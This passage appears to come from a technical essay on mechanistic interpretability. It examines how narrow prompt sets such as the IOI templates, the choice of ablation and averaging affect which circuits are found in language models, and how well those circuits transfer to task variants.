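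Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released in 2023, has 32 layers with eight experts each. Two experts run in each layer for each token, so a single token reaches 64 of the 256 experts. If no prompt in a set reaches a particular expert, that expert's weights played no part in the model's answers, which is as definite as finding that a line of code never ran.

But this measure saturates quickly. Developers usually train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly across experts, so that none is wasted. If every expert were equally likely to run and tokens were independent, the chance that a given Mixtral expert received none of 50 tokens would be 0.75⁵⁰, or about 6 in 10 million, so one short paragraph would almost certainly reach all 256 experts. Real routing is less even, but a fairly small amount of varied text would probably still reach them all.

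Counting complete routes would give far too many items to cover. There are 28 ways to choose two of the eight experts in each layer, so a token has 28³², or about 2 × 10⁴⁶, possible routes through the 32 layers. A compromise, similar to AFL's record of jumps, would count pairs of experts in successive layers. There are 8 × 8 × 31 = 1,984 such pairs, and one token reaches 124 of them.

Expert coverage is also coarse, because each Mixtral expert has about 176 million weights and could perform quite different computations. Much circuit research uses GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m, which have no experts.

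### Active neurons and neurons that matter

A component can be active without affecting the answer. Consider two neurons, A and B, whose outputs the network multiplies together, as the MLP blocks of Llama models do with pairs of values. On the clean prompt A is 3 and B is 0, so the result is 0. On the corrupted prompt A is 1 and B is 2, so the result is 2. Three ways of deciding which neurons the clean prompt reaches give three different answers:

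| Test on the clean prompt | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Is its output above 0? | Reached | Not reached |
| Does the result change if its output becomes 0? | Not reached (0 × 0 = 0) | Not reached (3 × 0 = 0) |
| Does the result change if it takes its corrupted value? | Not reached (1 × 0 = 0) | Reached (3 × 2 = 6) |

Neuron coverage is 50 percent because A is active, even though A has no effect. Causal coverage with corrupted values is also 50 percent, but it counts B instead, which matters because it is off. With zeros as the replacement, causal coverage is 0 percent.

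*Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) uses the importance of a network's components to judge how varied a test set is, a partial step from measuring activity to measuring effect. Circuit discovery offers a more direct definition, in which a prompt reaches an edge if ablating that edge changes the answer, or changes the logit difference by more than a set amount. Coverage is then the share of all edges in the model's graph that the prompts reach.

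Edges defined this way are much closer to what a circuit contains, but they depend on the tester's choice of corrupted prompt and of how large a change counts, as well as on the original prompt and the model. Redundancy can also hide an edge, as it can in activation patching. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs, although attribution scores give an estimate with less computation.

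Ren and colleagues included one measure based on connections, which they applied to three layers. It uses statistical tests, rather than ablation, to determine whether one neuron's output depends on another's. The 5,000 texts that reached 96.6 percent of Llama-2's neurons at the lowest threshold reached only 1.7 percent of these connections. Nobody knows how many of the connections any text could reach, so better prompts might not reach the other 98.3 percent.

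### Which properties of a branch survive?

None of the candidates has all the advantages of a branch outcome:

| Coverage item | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron above a threshold | A list fixed in advance | A natural cut-off, and any guarantee that reaching the item affects the answer |
| ReLU on-off pattern | A natural cut-off, and a link to the calculation performed | A list short enough to work through |
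| Expert | A fixed list, a definite yes or no, and certainty that unreached weights had no effect | Fine detail, and the ability to separate prompt sets once all the experts have run |
| Edge whose ablation changes the answer | A fixed list, and direct evidence of an effect | A natural cut-off, and independence from the tester's choice of corrupted prompt |

Causal edges are the most relevant of these candidates for a circuit-discovery prompt set, because the prompts could activate nearly every neuron and still miss most of the ways the model performs the task. Expert coverage is a quick first check for mixture-of-experts models, but only a low figure would be informative.

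## What does a circuit-discovery prompt set leave out?

An edge can only show a causal effect if the model's output on some prompt in the set depends on it, so the circuit will miss any edge that matters only on other prompts. The IOI set is a good example because researchers have used it heavily and the full procedure for generating its prompts is public.

### Inside the IOI prompt set

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced the IOI task, with prompts generated from 15 templates. One is "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]", where the model has to predict the final name. Each template has a twin that swaps the first two names. Researchers call the two versions BABA and ABBA, after the order of names in the completed sentence.

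The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words. There are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ways to pick a giver and a recipient. Thirteen of the templates have slots for a place and an object, and the other two, which are about an argument, have neither. If the list contains ten places and ten objects, the number of possible prompts is

2 × 9,900 × (13 × 10 × 10 + 2) ≈ 25.8 million

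(With 20 of each, it would be about 103 million.)

Almost all of this variety comes from swapping words within only 30 sentence patterns, counting both name orders. Similarly, running the fee program for every age from 18 to 100 uses 83 different inputs, but they all take the same branch at `age < 18`.

Later versions differ in size. The one that Conmy and colleagues used has eight objects, which *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) lists as ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has 43 templates, 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places. It has less than three times as many templates as the original, but each can be filled in hundreds or thousands of times as many ways.

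Someone asked to define the task might say that the model has to work out who receives something. In all 15 templates, however, the word "and" joins the two names at their first mention, one of these people then gives or says something, and the prompt ends with "to". Many ordinary ways of describing the same event never occur:

| Missing case | Example prompt | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient comes straight after the verb | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave | Mary |
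| A pronoun replaces the giver's name | When Mary and John went to the store, he gave a drink to | Mary |
| The two people enter separately | Mary met John at the store. John gave a drink to | Mary |
| There is a third person | After Anna, Tom and Lucy arrived at the park, Tom and Anna handed a ball to | Lucy |
| The people have no names | The nurse and the doctor went to the store. The doctor gave a drink to the | nurse |

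The templates also allow a shortcut, because the recipient's name appears once in every prompt and the giver's appears twice. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that solves the task: find all the names, discard the repeated one, and output the remaining one. They argue that their circuit of 26 attention heads carries it out. The algorithm never uses the verb, so these prompts can't show whether GPT-2 small can also work out who gives things to whom.

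Wang and colleagues tried prompts that break the shortcut of discarding repeated names. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives Mary the milk, so that both names appear twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name on 23.4 percent of prompts, compared with 0.7 percent on the original set. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. But the model still preferred the right name on more than three quarters of the prompts that repeated both names, and Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand how. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) turns the idea into two full prompt sets, DoubleIO and TripleIO, in which the recipient's name appears again before the final gift.

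Many researchers also discard the prompts that the model gets wrong. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses an equal mix of ABBA and BABA prompts and keeps only those the model gets right. This makes sense if the aim is to explain how the model succeeds. But on the prompts with two repeated names, the same filter would remove the 23.4 percent on which some other computation outweighs the right answer. Those prompts may be the best evidence that such a computation exists.

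### Why researchers write such narrow prompts

Templates make the measurements possible. The logit difference compares the scores of two single tokens, so it works best if each name is one token. Patching copies activations between prompts position by position, so if the corrupted prompt started with a two-token name instead of "Mary", every later word would shift by one position and the activation from "store" would be copied to the comma.

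Wang and colleagues therefore chose only words that are one token long. They also averaged activations separately for each template, because the same position might hold a verb in one template and a name in another. Rai and colleagues kept the clean and corrupted prompts the same length for similar reasons. The requirement also limited their arithmetic experiments to Llama-3.1-8B, because the tokenizers of their other two models split most two- and three-digit numbers into multiple tokens.

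Most automatic methods add up each edge's scores over all positions, so positions don't need to match across different pairs of prompts. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this summing can distort the ranking of edges. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0, as if it did nothing. An edge that scores 2 at a single position ranks below one that scores 1.5 at two positions. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 17.1 percent of the top 1 percent of edges differed between rankings with and without cancellation between positions, compared with only 3.9 percent between rankings from different samples of prompts.

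Haklay and colleagues instead score each edge separately at each position. On the greater-than task, the resulting circuits were as faithful as the ordinary method's but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. However, the prompts must again be aligned, because averaging over them only makes sense if a position has the same role in every prompt.

Haklay and colleagues' solution is a schema that divides every prompt into labelled spans. For example, "war" and "Black Plague" in two greater-than prompts would both get the label "Subject", although one is longer. The method scores edges between individual tokens, adds up the scores for each pair of spans, and averages the totals over the prompts. It then builds a circuit between spans and converts it back into edges between tokens to test it on a particular prompt. The researchers had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write and apply the schemas.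 When they also gave it the tokens that most influenced the studied model's answer, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-written schemas.

A schema allows prompts of different lengths, but the spans must still come in the same order. The appendix to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* therefore splits IOI into an ABBA set and a BABA set, and the main results use only ABBA. A sentence like "John gave Mary a drink" would also need its own schema.

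### Three ways to miss a mechanism

A circuit can leave out a mechanism because no prompt in the set activates it. If GPT-2 small has a separate mechanism for finding the recipient when the giver is called "he", no experiment on the IOI set will detect it or show that anything is missing.

Circuit discovery can also miss a mechanism that is active on every prompt, if it is equally active on the clean and corrupted prompts. An edge that carries a signal of 3 on both prompts has an EAP score of (3 − 3) × slope = 0, however much the answer depends on it.

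Wang and colleagues had to avoid a version of this problem when they ablated heads by replacing their outputs with averages over a set of prompts. Averaging removes whatever varies between the prompts but keeps whatever is constant. IOI prompts always repeat one name, so an average over them would keep the signal that a name is repeated, and a circuit could succeed without any heads to detect the repetition. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

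In Conmy and colleagues' version, both prompts in a pair have the same place and object, so the effect of anything that responds only to the object cancels out. To see how much this matters, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested the published IOI circuit on a million pairs in which the corrupted prompt could have a different place and object. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's was 5.15, compared with 0.59 when the place and object matched, as in the original set.

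They argue that a correct IOI circuit shouldn't need the place or object, since Wang and colleagues' algorithm uses neither. But the divergence covers every possible next word, so some of the increase may come from components that help the model predict what usually follows "gave a basketball to" and have little to do with choosing between Mary and John. The result shows that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to the object and affect the prediction, but not that all of those parts help perform the task.

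Finally, averaging can bury a mechanism that only a few prompts call for. Suppose an edge scores 1.0 on 5 percent of the prompts and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.05. Another edge scores 0.2 on the other 95 percent, which gives an average of 0.19. The second edge ranks higher, although the first has five times as much effect where it matters. For the two to tie, the share p of prompts that use the first edge would have to satisfy

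p × 1.0 = (1 − p) × 0.2

which gives p = 1/6, or about 17 percent.

Averaging can also hide an edge whose scores have opposite signs on different prompts. An edge that scores 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half averages 0. Haklay and colleagues credit Kramár and colleagues with noticing this problem. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation, but doesn't help detect an edge that matters on only a few prompts.

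Researchers usually test a circuit with another average, which can hide the same omission. If a circuit works perfectly on 95 percent of prompts and recovers nothing on the rest, its faithfulness will be about 0.95 (assuming the full model has a similar logit difference on both groups). *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that the IOI circuit's scores vary enormously between individual prompts, and few are close to 100 percent even though the average looks reasonable. The circuit also scores systematically higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, a difference that a combined average hides.

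The worst cases can suggest what is missing. In the ten pairs with the highest divergence, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the object given was a kiss in four and a necklace in two. They suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts but become active for romantic objects. This is only a hypothesis, and the object in the other four pairs, including the worst, was a basketball. Each of the eight possible objects appears in about an eighth of the prompts, so the circuit could do badly on one of them without changing the average much. They expect it might also fail on objects outside these eight.

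### Two tasks in one prompt set

To see what a method returns when a prompt set definitely contains more than one mechanism, Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from different tasks. One of their mixtures combined addition problems such as "10 + 50 =" with entity-binding prompts about objects in boxes. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B with 600 prompts per circuit, kept the top 5 percent of edges, and tested every circuit on 200 new prompts from each task. The faithfulness scores were:

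| Prompts used for discovery | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The arithmetic circuit does worse on entity binding than the fully ablated model, and the entity-binding circuit recovers little of the arithmetic. Yet the circuit from the mixture does well on both. (Its 0.70 isn't clearly better than the 0.60 of the dedicated circuit, because resampling the test prompts can shift entity-binding scores on this model by about 0.1.)

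The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the two single-task circuits, rather than a general mechanism that handles both tasks. Of its edges, 28 percent were in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the arithmetic circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent in neither. The model has roughly a million edges, so a 5 percent circuit can hold about 50,000, enough to include much of both circuits.

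A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. A circuit that contains the edges for two mechanisms can reproduce both behaviours, and adding a third mechanism needn't lower its faithfulness. The full model, for example, contains every mechanism and has a faithfulness of exactly 1 on any prompt set. High faithfulness therefore can't show that a prompt set involves only one mechanism.

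The effect also appears with other pairs of tasks. Rai and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and task pair with EAP-IG, and every half-and-half circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for completing repeated sequences scored −0.47 on IOI, but the half-and-half circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. When they repeated this case by ablating each edge directly instead of estimating its effect, the half-and-half circuit scored 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on the sequences.

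Whether a mixed prompt set yields a combined circuit or one that performs poorly on some of the prompts can depend on the scoring method. With plain EAP, the circuit from the arithmetic and entity-binding mixture scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding. Testing the two tasks separately exposes that failure, but a researcher who didn't know there were two tasks would see only an average.

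Rai and colleagues also varied the mixture in steps of 10 percent. With EAP-IG on Llama, both tasks scored close to their dedicated circuits across the mixtures. In GPT-2 small, IOI reached 88 percent of its dedicated circuit's score when it supplied 30 percent of the prompts, and matched it at 40 percent. So a minority task can survive averaging with a smaller share than the 17 percent in the two-edge example, probably because the circuit keeps thousands of edges and most competing edges score close to zero. The experiment didn't include shares below 10 percent, so it provides little evidence about a mechanism that only one prompt in twenty uses.

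Real prompt sets rarely combine addition with boxes, but even a single task may involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found that circuits from one variant of a task often fail on another, and propose grouping prompts by their attribution scores before looking for circuits.

### The ablation is part of the task

Even a complete list of clean prompts doesn't fully specify what a researcher is studying. With the usual IOI pairs, the circuit only has to choose Mary over John, because both prompts in a pair call for a name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* argues that how a researcher ablates the rest of the model determines whether the circuit also has to recognise that a name should come next.

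Suppose one component outputs a signal of 2, meaning "a name comes next", and another outputs a signal of 3, meaning "the name is Mary". On the corrupted prompt, a name still comes next, so the first signal is still 2, but the second is 0. A researcher who replaces each component's output with its value on the corrupted prompt sees no effect from replacing the first component and leaves it out of the circuit. The circuit still works in the test because the replacement value is also 2. If the researcher replaces outputs with zeros instead, the 2 disappears, and the circuit has to include the first component.

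Neither circuit is wrong. One explains how the model chooses a name once a name is due, and the other explains how it comes to output that name at all. But the metric has to be able to distinguish them. A component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally doesn't change the gap between them, so the logit difference would miss it even with zero ablation. Kullback–Leibler divergence would usually detect it, because ablating the component would make names less likely compared with other words.

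Averages fall in between, depending on which prompts are averaged. An average over prompts with three unrelated names preserves the signal that a name comes next. An average over ordinary web text would mostly remove that signal, since most words there don't precede a name.

In one example, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers that a compiler called tracr had built to run a known program, so the correct circuit should have been known. ACDC did poorly when it patched in corrupted values but recovered the circuit perfectly when it patched in zeros. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* traces the poor result to the reference circuit, which listed the edges the model needs under zero ablation. Some of the information those edges carry is the same for every input, so corrupted values leave it intact and ACDC correctly removes the edges. When the reference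 circuit was defined with the same kind of ablation as the search, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

A circuit's measured faithfulness also depends on what is ablated. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieves 87 percent of the full model's logit difference, but they ablated only whole heads outside the circuit. This left every connection between the remaining heads in place, including some that their circuit diagram doesn't contain. When *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* ablated those connections as well, the figure rose to nearly 150 percent. The circuit's logit difference between the right and wrong names is then much larger than the full model's, so by this test the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour less accurately than the original figure suggests.

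Some tasks have no obvious corrupted prompt. Haklay and colleagues studied gender bias with sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two professions. They noticed that different ways of corrupting these sentences would identify different components, so they used an average over four kinds of prompt instead. Two researchers could therefore use the same clean prompts, choose different ablations, and correctly report different circuits. Anyone reporting a coverage figure for a prompt set would have to specify the corrupted prompts and the ablation along with the clean prompts.

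## Do circuits found on narrow templates hold on other prompts?

Researchers test how well a circuit generalizes by scoring it on prompts that were not used to find it. Some tests only recombine the words of the original template. Others reword the task or use prompts on which the published explanation of the circuit predicts failure.

### New combinations of the same words

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three published circuits for failures that averages hide. Two were the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small. The third handles the docstring task, in which a four-layer model predicts which parameter a Python function's partly written documentation will describe next.

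For each task, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one, which makes a million pairs. For each pair, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. If the full model is almost certain of its answer, a divergence of d means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of about e^(−d), which is about 55 percent for a divergence of 0.59 and about 0.6 percent for 5.15.

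The original studies had paired their prompts more restrictively. Besides matching the place and object in IOI pairs, they kept the event and century the same in greater-than pairs and changed only the parameter names in docstring pairs. The researchers therefore repeated the test on a million pairs of this kind:

| Circuit | Mean, free pairing | Maximum, free pairing | Mean, original pairing | Maximum, original pairing |
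|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Most of the average divergence under free pairing disappears with the original pairing. The original pairing is the fairer test of the earlier researchers' claims, because they never claimed that their circuits work without the details that free pairing removes, even if the tasks don't require those details. The greater-than circuit passes this test easily, since its worst result in a million is about as good as the IOI circuit's average.

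The IOI circuit sometimes fails even with the original pairing. It diverged from the full model by 0.42 or less on half of the pairs, and by more than 2.49 on only one in a hundred. But in all ten bad cases that the researchers print, the full model ranked the recipient first and the circuit ranked the giver first. After "Jacob gave a necklace to", for example, the full model's top prediction was Stephen and the circuit's was Jacob.

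Seven of those ten prompts mention a kiss or a necklace, when chance would give two or three. Both prompts in each pair contained the same object, so losing information about the object can't explain these failures. When the researchers grouped the freely paired results by object, the most extreme divergences were especially high for kisses and necklaces, although other objects and some combinations of object and place also did badly. This makes a separate response to romantic objects more plausible than the ten prompts alone would, but nobody has yet found the components responsible.

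The docstring failures have a different pattern. Under free pairing, seven of the ten worst pairs shared a single corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called `file`. In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", although the function in the clean prompt had no such parameter. The ablated part of the model was therefore passing on enough of the corrupted prompt to override the circuit. These seven cases aren't independent, because each corrupted prompt appears in 1,000 pairs. Shared prompts also complicate the researchers' bound on how many samples a worst-case estimate needs. The researchers could not statistically confirm any general explanation of the docstring failures.

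The worst greater-than cases have a simpler explanation. A war that starts in 1694 has only five possible two-digit endings, compared with 98 for one that starts in 1601. The full model's predictions for the two prompts differ greatly, so anything that leaks from the corrupted prompt moves the circuit's output far from the full model's. Even so, the circuit's top prediction matched the full model's in all ten of the worst pairs.

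The highest divergences from free pairing need some caution because they are hard to reconcile with the printed predictions. In two of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit still ranked the right name first, but the reported divergences are 13.50 and 13.35. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the circuit's top prediction must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. A model that assigns nearly all its probability to the same name could therefore diverge from the circuit by at most about 11. This discrepancy is another reason to give the original pairing more weight.

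### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai and colleagues wrote seven variants of IOI, seventeen of entity binding, five of addition and three of sequence completion, a task in which the model continues a repeated list of names. Each variant keeps the rule that connects the input to the answer but changes the prompt's wording, complexity or subject matter. For example, an addition problem might have three numbers instead of two, or ask for the sum in words.

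They found a circuit for each variant, always keeping the top 5 percent of edges. They then paired variants that differ in one respect and tested each circuit on the other variant's prompts. After excluding tasks a model did poorly on and one pair with unstable scores, they had 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

A low score on new prompts doesn't necessarily mean that a circuit has failed to transfer, because some prompts are harder for every circuit. Rai and colleagues therefore compare it with the circuit discovered on those prompts:

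shortfall of A's circuit on B = (faithfulness of B's circuit on B) − (faithfulness of A's circuit on B)

To estimate how large a shortfall could arise by chance, they draw two random samples of 200 from each variant's 200 test prompts, allowing repeats, and score the variant's own circuit on both. They do this 2,000 times and call the 95th percentile of the differences between the two scores the noise floor. Its median across variants is 0.056, but it ranges from 0.013 for one form of addition to 0.219 for one form of entity binding. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' noise floors.

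In GPT-2 small, for example, the circuit found on BABA prompts scores 0.85 on them, while the circuit found on ABBA prompts scores only 0.52 there. The shortfall is 0.33, and the transfer fails. In the other direction, the BABA circuit scores 0.55 on ABBA prompts, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59, so that transfer succeeds. This pair transfers one way, as do most of the others:

| Task | Both ways | One way | Neither way |
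|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task and are less informative than the differences between tasks. Sequence-completion circuits transferred every time, while only three of the 21 IOI pairs transferred both ways.

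### What a one-way transfer can mean

Suppose A's circuit works on B's prompts, but B's circuit doesn't work on A's. One explanation is that the mechanism for A includes all of the mechanism for B and something more. A model might handle an IOI prompt with three people by using the mechanism for two people plus an extra step. Rai and colleagues also allow for two distinct mechanisms that partly overlap.

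But B's circuit may also be a poor one. On lists of three objects, Qwen's circuit for three-object lists scores only 0.41, while its circuits for every other length from two to eight score at least 0.82. The three-object circuit also falls well short on all the other lengths. All six pairs that include it therefore count as one-way transfers, although nothing suggests that Qwen handles three objects differently. The noise floor doesn't account for this, because it measures how much a fixed circuit's score varies with the test prompts, not how much the circuit would change if the researchers found it again from different prompts.

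A shortfall can also be statistically clear but too small to matter. Two of the five addition pairs count as one-way because the noise floors for that task are so low, even though no addition circuit fell short by more than about 0.03. By contrast, at least one circuit fell short by more than 0.2 in seven of the 21 IOI pairs.

Another problem with using the shortfall is that a higher faithfulness score counts as better, although the best score is 1. Qwen's circuit for eight-object lists scores 1.98 on two-object lists, where the dedicated circuit scores 1.11. Rai and colleagues count this as a successful transfer, but the circuit favours the right answer much more strongly than the model does, so it describes the model poorly on those prompts.

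The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the strongest evidence that variants can use different mechanisms. For each pair, the table gives the transferred circuit's score, with the score of the dedicated circuit in brackets:

| Model | Variants A and B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI with names; with letters | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |
| Qwen | IOI with names; with letters | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) |
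| Llama | IOI with names; with letters | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
| Llama | IOI with three people; with an extra clause | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.73 (0.98) |
| Llama | Entity binding, first object; eighth object | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.79 (0.97) |
| Qwen | Entity binding, third object; eighth object | 0.39 (0.93) | 0.96 (1.08) |
| Qwen | Entity binding, fourth object; eighth object | 0.63 (0.93) | 0.92 (0.98) |

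The last two rows are less convincing than the others. Qwen's circuit for the eighth object scores 0.96 on questions about the third, which is closer to 1 than the dedicated circuit's 1.08. In the final row, the drop from 0.98 to 0.92 barely exceeds the noise floor of 0.053. The failure between names and letters is the most reliable, because it occurs in both directions in all three models.

### Entity binding by position

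The entity-binding variants in the table all list the same eight objects in eight boxes. They differ only in which box the final question is about, so the vocabulary, length and grammar stay the same. A researcher trying to build a representative prompt set could easily overlook the choice of box, or ask only about the first one.

For Qwen, the circuits found on questions about the first and eighth objects score as follows:

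| Position of the object | First-object circuit | Eighth-object circuit | Dedicated circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Rai and colleagues say the first-object circuit falls from 0.93 to 0.27. In their full results, however, it scores 0.80 on its own prompts, and 0.93 is the eighth-object circuit's score at position 8. The relevant comparison is between the two circuits at position 8, where the first-object circuit still scores much lower, by 0.66.

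The first-object circuit's score declines gradually up to the seventh object, staying between 0.68 and 0.89, then falls to 0.27 on the eighth. Someone who tested only the first seven positions would have had little reason to expect that drop. Llama's first-object circuit also does worst at the end of the list, where its score drops from 0.76 to 0.52.

The eighth-object circuit does much better on the other positions, never scoring below 0.86, although its 1.22 on the first object is an overshoot. A researcher limited to questions about one position would therefore have learned more about Qwen from the last object than from the first. This isn't obvious from the prompts, since the first object is the simpler choice.

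List length matters too. Qwen's circuit for two-object lists scores 0.68 on eight-object lists, compared with 1.06 for the circuit found on those lists. Rai and colleagues cite *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), in which Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found three interacting mechanisms in entity binding where earlier circuit research had identified only one. If models combine these mechanisms differently at different points in a list, that could explain why Rai and colleagues saw circuits lose faithfulness with position, but their transfer scores alone don't show that it does.

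### IOI prompts that repeat both names

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports what looks like the opposite result. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had published for GPT-2 small, using prompts that the circuit's algorithm should not be able to solve. That algorithm discards the repeated name.

A DoubleIO prompt repeats both names, as in "When Mary and John went to the park, Mary was cheerful. John gave a drink to". If the circuit discards every repeated name, it has nothing left to output. A TripleIO prompt mentions Mary once more before John gives the drink, so if the circuit discards the most repeated name, it should answer John. The researchers tested 200 prompts of each kind, and the circuit handled both very well:

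| Prompts | Logit difference of the full model | Logit difference of the circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The last column is their measure of faithfulness, which doesn't subtract the ablated baseline. A logit difference of 1.23 means the model favours Mary over John by odds of about 3.4 to 1. For the circuit alone, the odds are about 24 to 1.

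To explain why the circuit does better than the model that contains it, the researchers compared where each attention head directs its attention in the circuit and in the full model. On an ordinary IOI prompt, the main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that this name has already occurred.
2. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads pick up that signal and steer later heads away from John. ("S" stands for the subject of the sentence, the giver.)
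3. Name-mover heads attend to the other name, Mary, and copy it to the output.

In a DoubleIO prompt, the second "Mary" activates the same detectors, so in the full model the S-inhibition heads receive two signals, one against John and one against Mary. One of these heads, 8.6, divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, which weakens the model's preference for Mary. Two others still attend mostly to John, which may be why the model usually answers correctly.

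On the original prompts, only John occurs twice, so only the path from the second "John" to the detectors had a substantial effect, and Wang and colleagues included only that path in the circuit. When the researchers test this circuit on DoubleIO, they replace everything outside it with averages, including the signal from the second "Mary". The detectors then signal only John's repetition, head 8.6 gives his name more than twice as much attention as Mary's, and the name-mover heads output Mary with little competition from John.

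The researchers call this S2 Hacking, after the second mention of the subject. It is a by-product of how they isolate the circuit, which they acknowledge. The ablation removes the information that makes DoubleIO difficult, so the circuit is effectively run on the original task.

### Does the IOI circuit generalise?

Whether this result counts as generalisation depends on what the circuit is for. The IOI circuit works as a small network that completes such sentences correctly, but it fails as an explanation of how GPT-2 small completes them. The failure is worse on TripleIO, where the circuit's logit difference stays above 3 while the model's drops to 1.23. A researcher who reported only how often the circuit was right would miss this failure.

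A second experiment gives better evidence for generalisation. Nainani and colleagues used the method that had produced the original circuit to measure the effect of every head in the model on the new prompts, and found the same 26 heads in the same roles. The DoubleIO circuit contains all 110 edges of the original plus ten that carry information from the second "Mary", and the TripleIO circuit has ten more for the third. With these additions, the circuits' logit differences fall to 1.62 and 0.97, about 77 and 79 percent of the full model's.

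GPT-2 small seems to reuse the original circuit's heads on the new prompts, but that circuit lacks connections the heads need there. The three-step algorithm doesn't carry over either, because it gives no way to choose between two repeated names. One possible clue is an early head that attends mainly to whichever name came first. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when the recipient comes first, but how they choose between the names remains largely unexplained. The evidence also comes from only one small model and from sentences that closely follow the original pattern.

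Rai and colleagues' prompts with an extra clause are a useful comparison because they also mention the recipient a second time ("Mary was talking on the phone"). In GPT-2 small, the circuit they found on ordinary prompts scores 0.61 on these, slightly above the dedicated circuit's 0.56 and far below the 1.29 on DoubleIO. A likely reason is that their method doesn't distinguish positions, so it keeps or removes a detector's input for both names at once. The circuit therefore can't keep the path from "John" while losing the one from "Mary", which is what causes S2 Hacking. But the two studies also used different ablations and circuits of very different sizes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

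Testing with several ablations can help expose such effects. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for discovering and evaluating circuits, supports ablation with zeros and with two kinds of average, and reports a score for each. If a circuit did well on new prompts under only one of them, the choice of ablation would be a likely explanation. But all three would remove the signal from the second "Mary", so agreement between them wouldn't rule out S2 Hacking. Comparing the circuit's logit difference with the full model's on each variant is a more direct check.

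### Changes that circuits survived and changes that broke them

Circuits transferred best to prompts that needed the same kind of answer, found in much the same way. Sequence-completion circuits worked whether the model had to match two, three or four earlier names. Llama's addition circuits worked almost as well when the problem included another number or was phrased as a question.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that a circuit for subject-verb agreement also works on other templates and on naturalistic sentences. In the main template, the circuit scored 83 percent on a test of whether it is sufficient for agreement. It scored 82 percent with held-out nouns and 85 percent with held-out verbs. The researchers also changed the positions of the subject and verb in six ways, and the circuit scored between 81 and 88 percent on most of these variants.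 The exception was adding an adverb just before the verb. The adverb doesn't change whether the verb should be singular or plural, but the model then has to predict the verb from a different kind of word.

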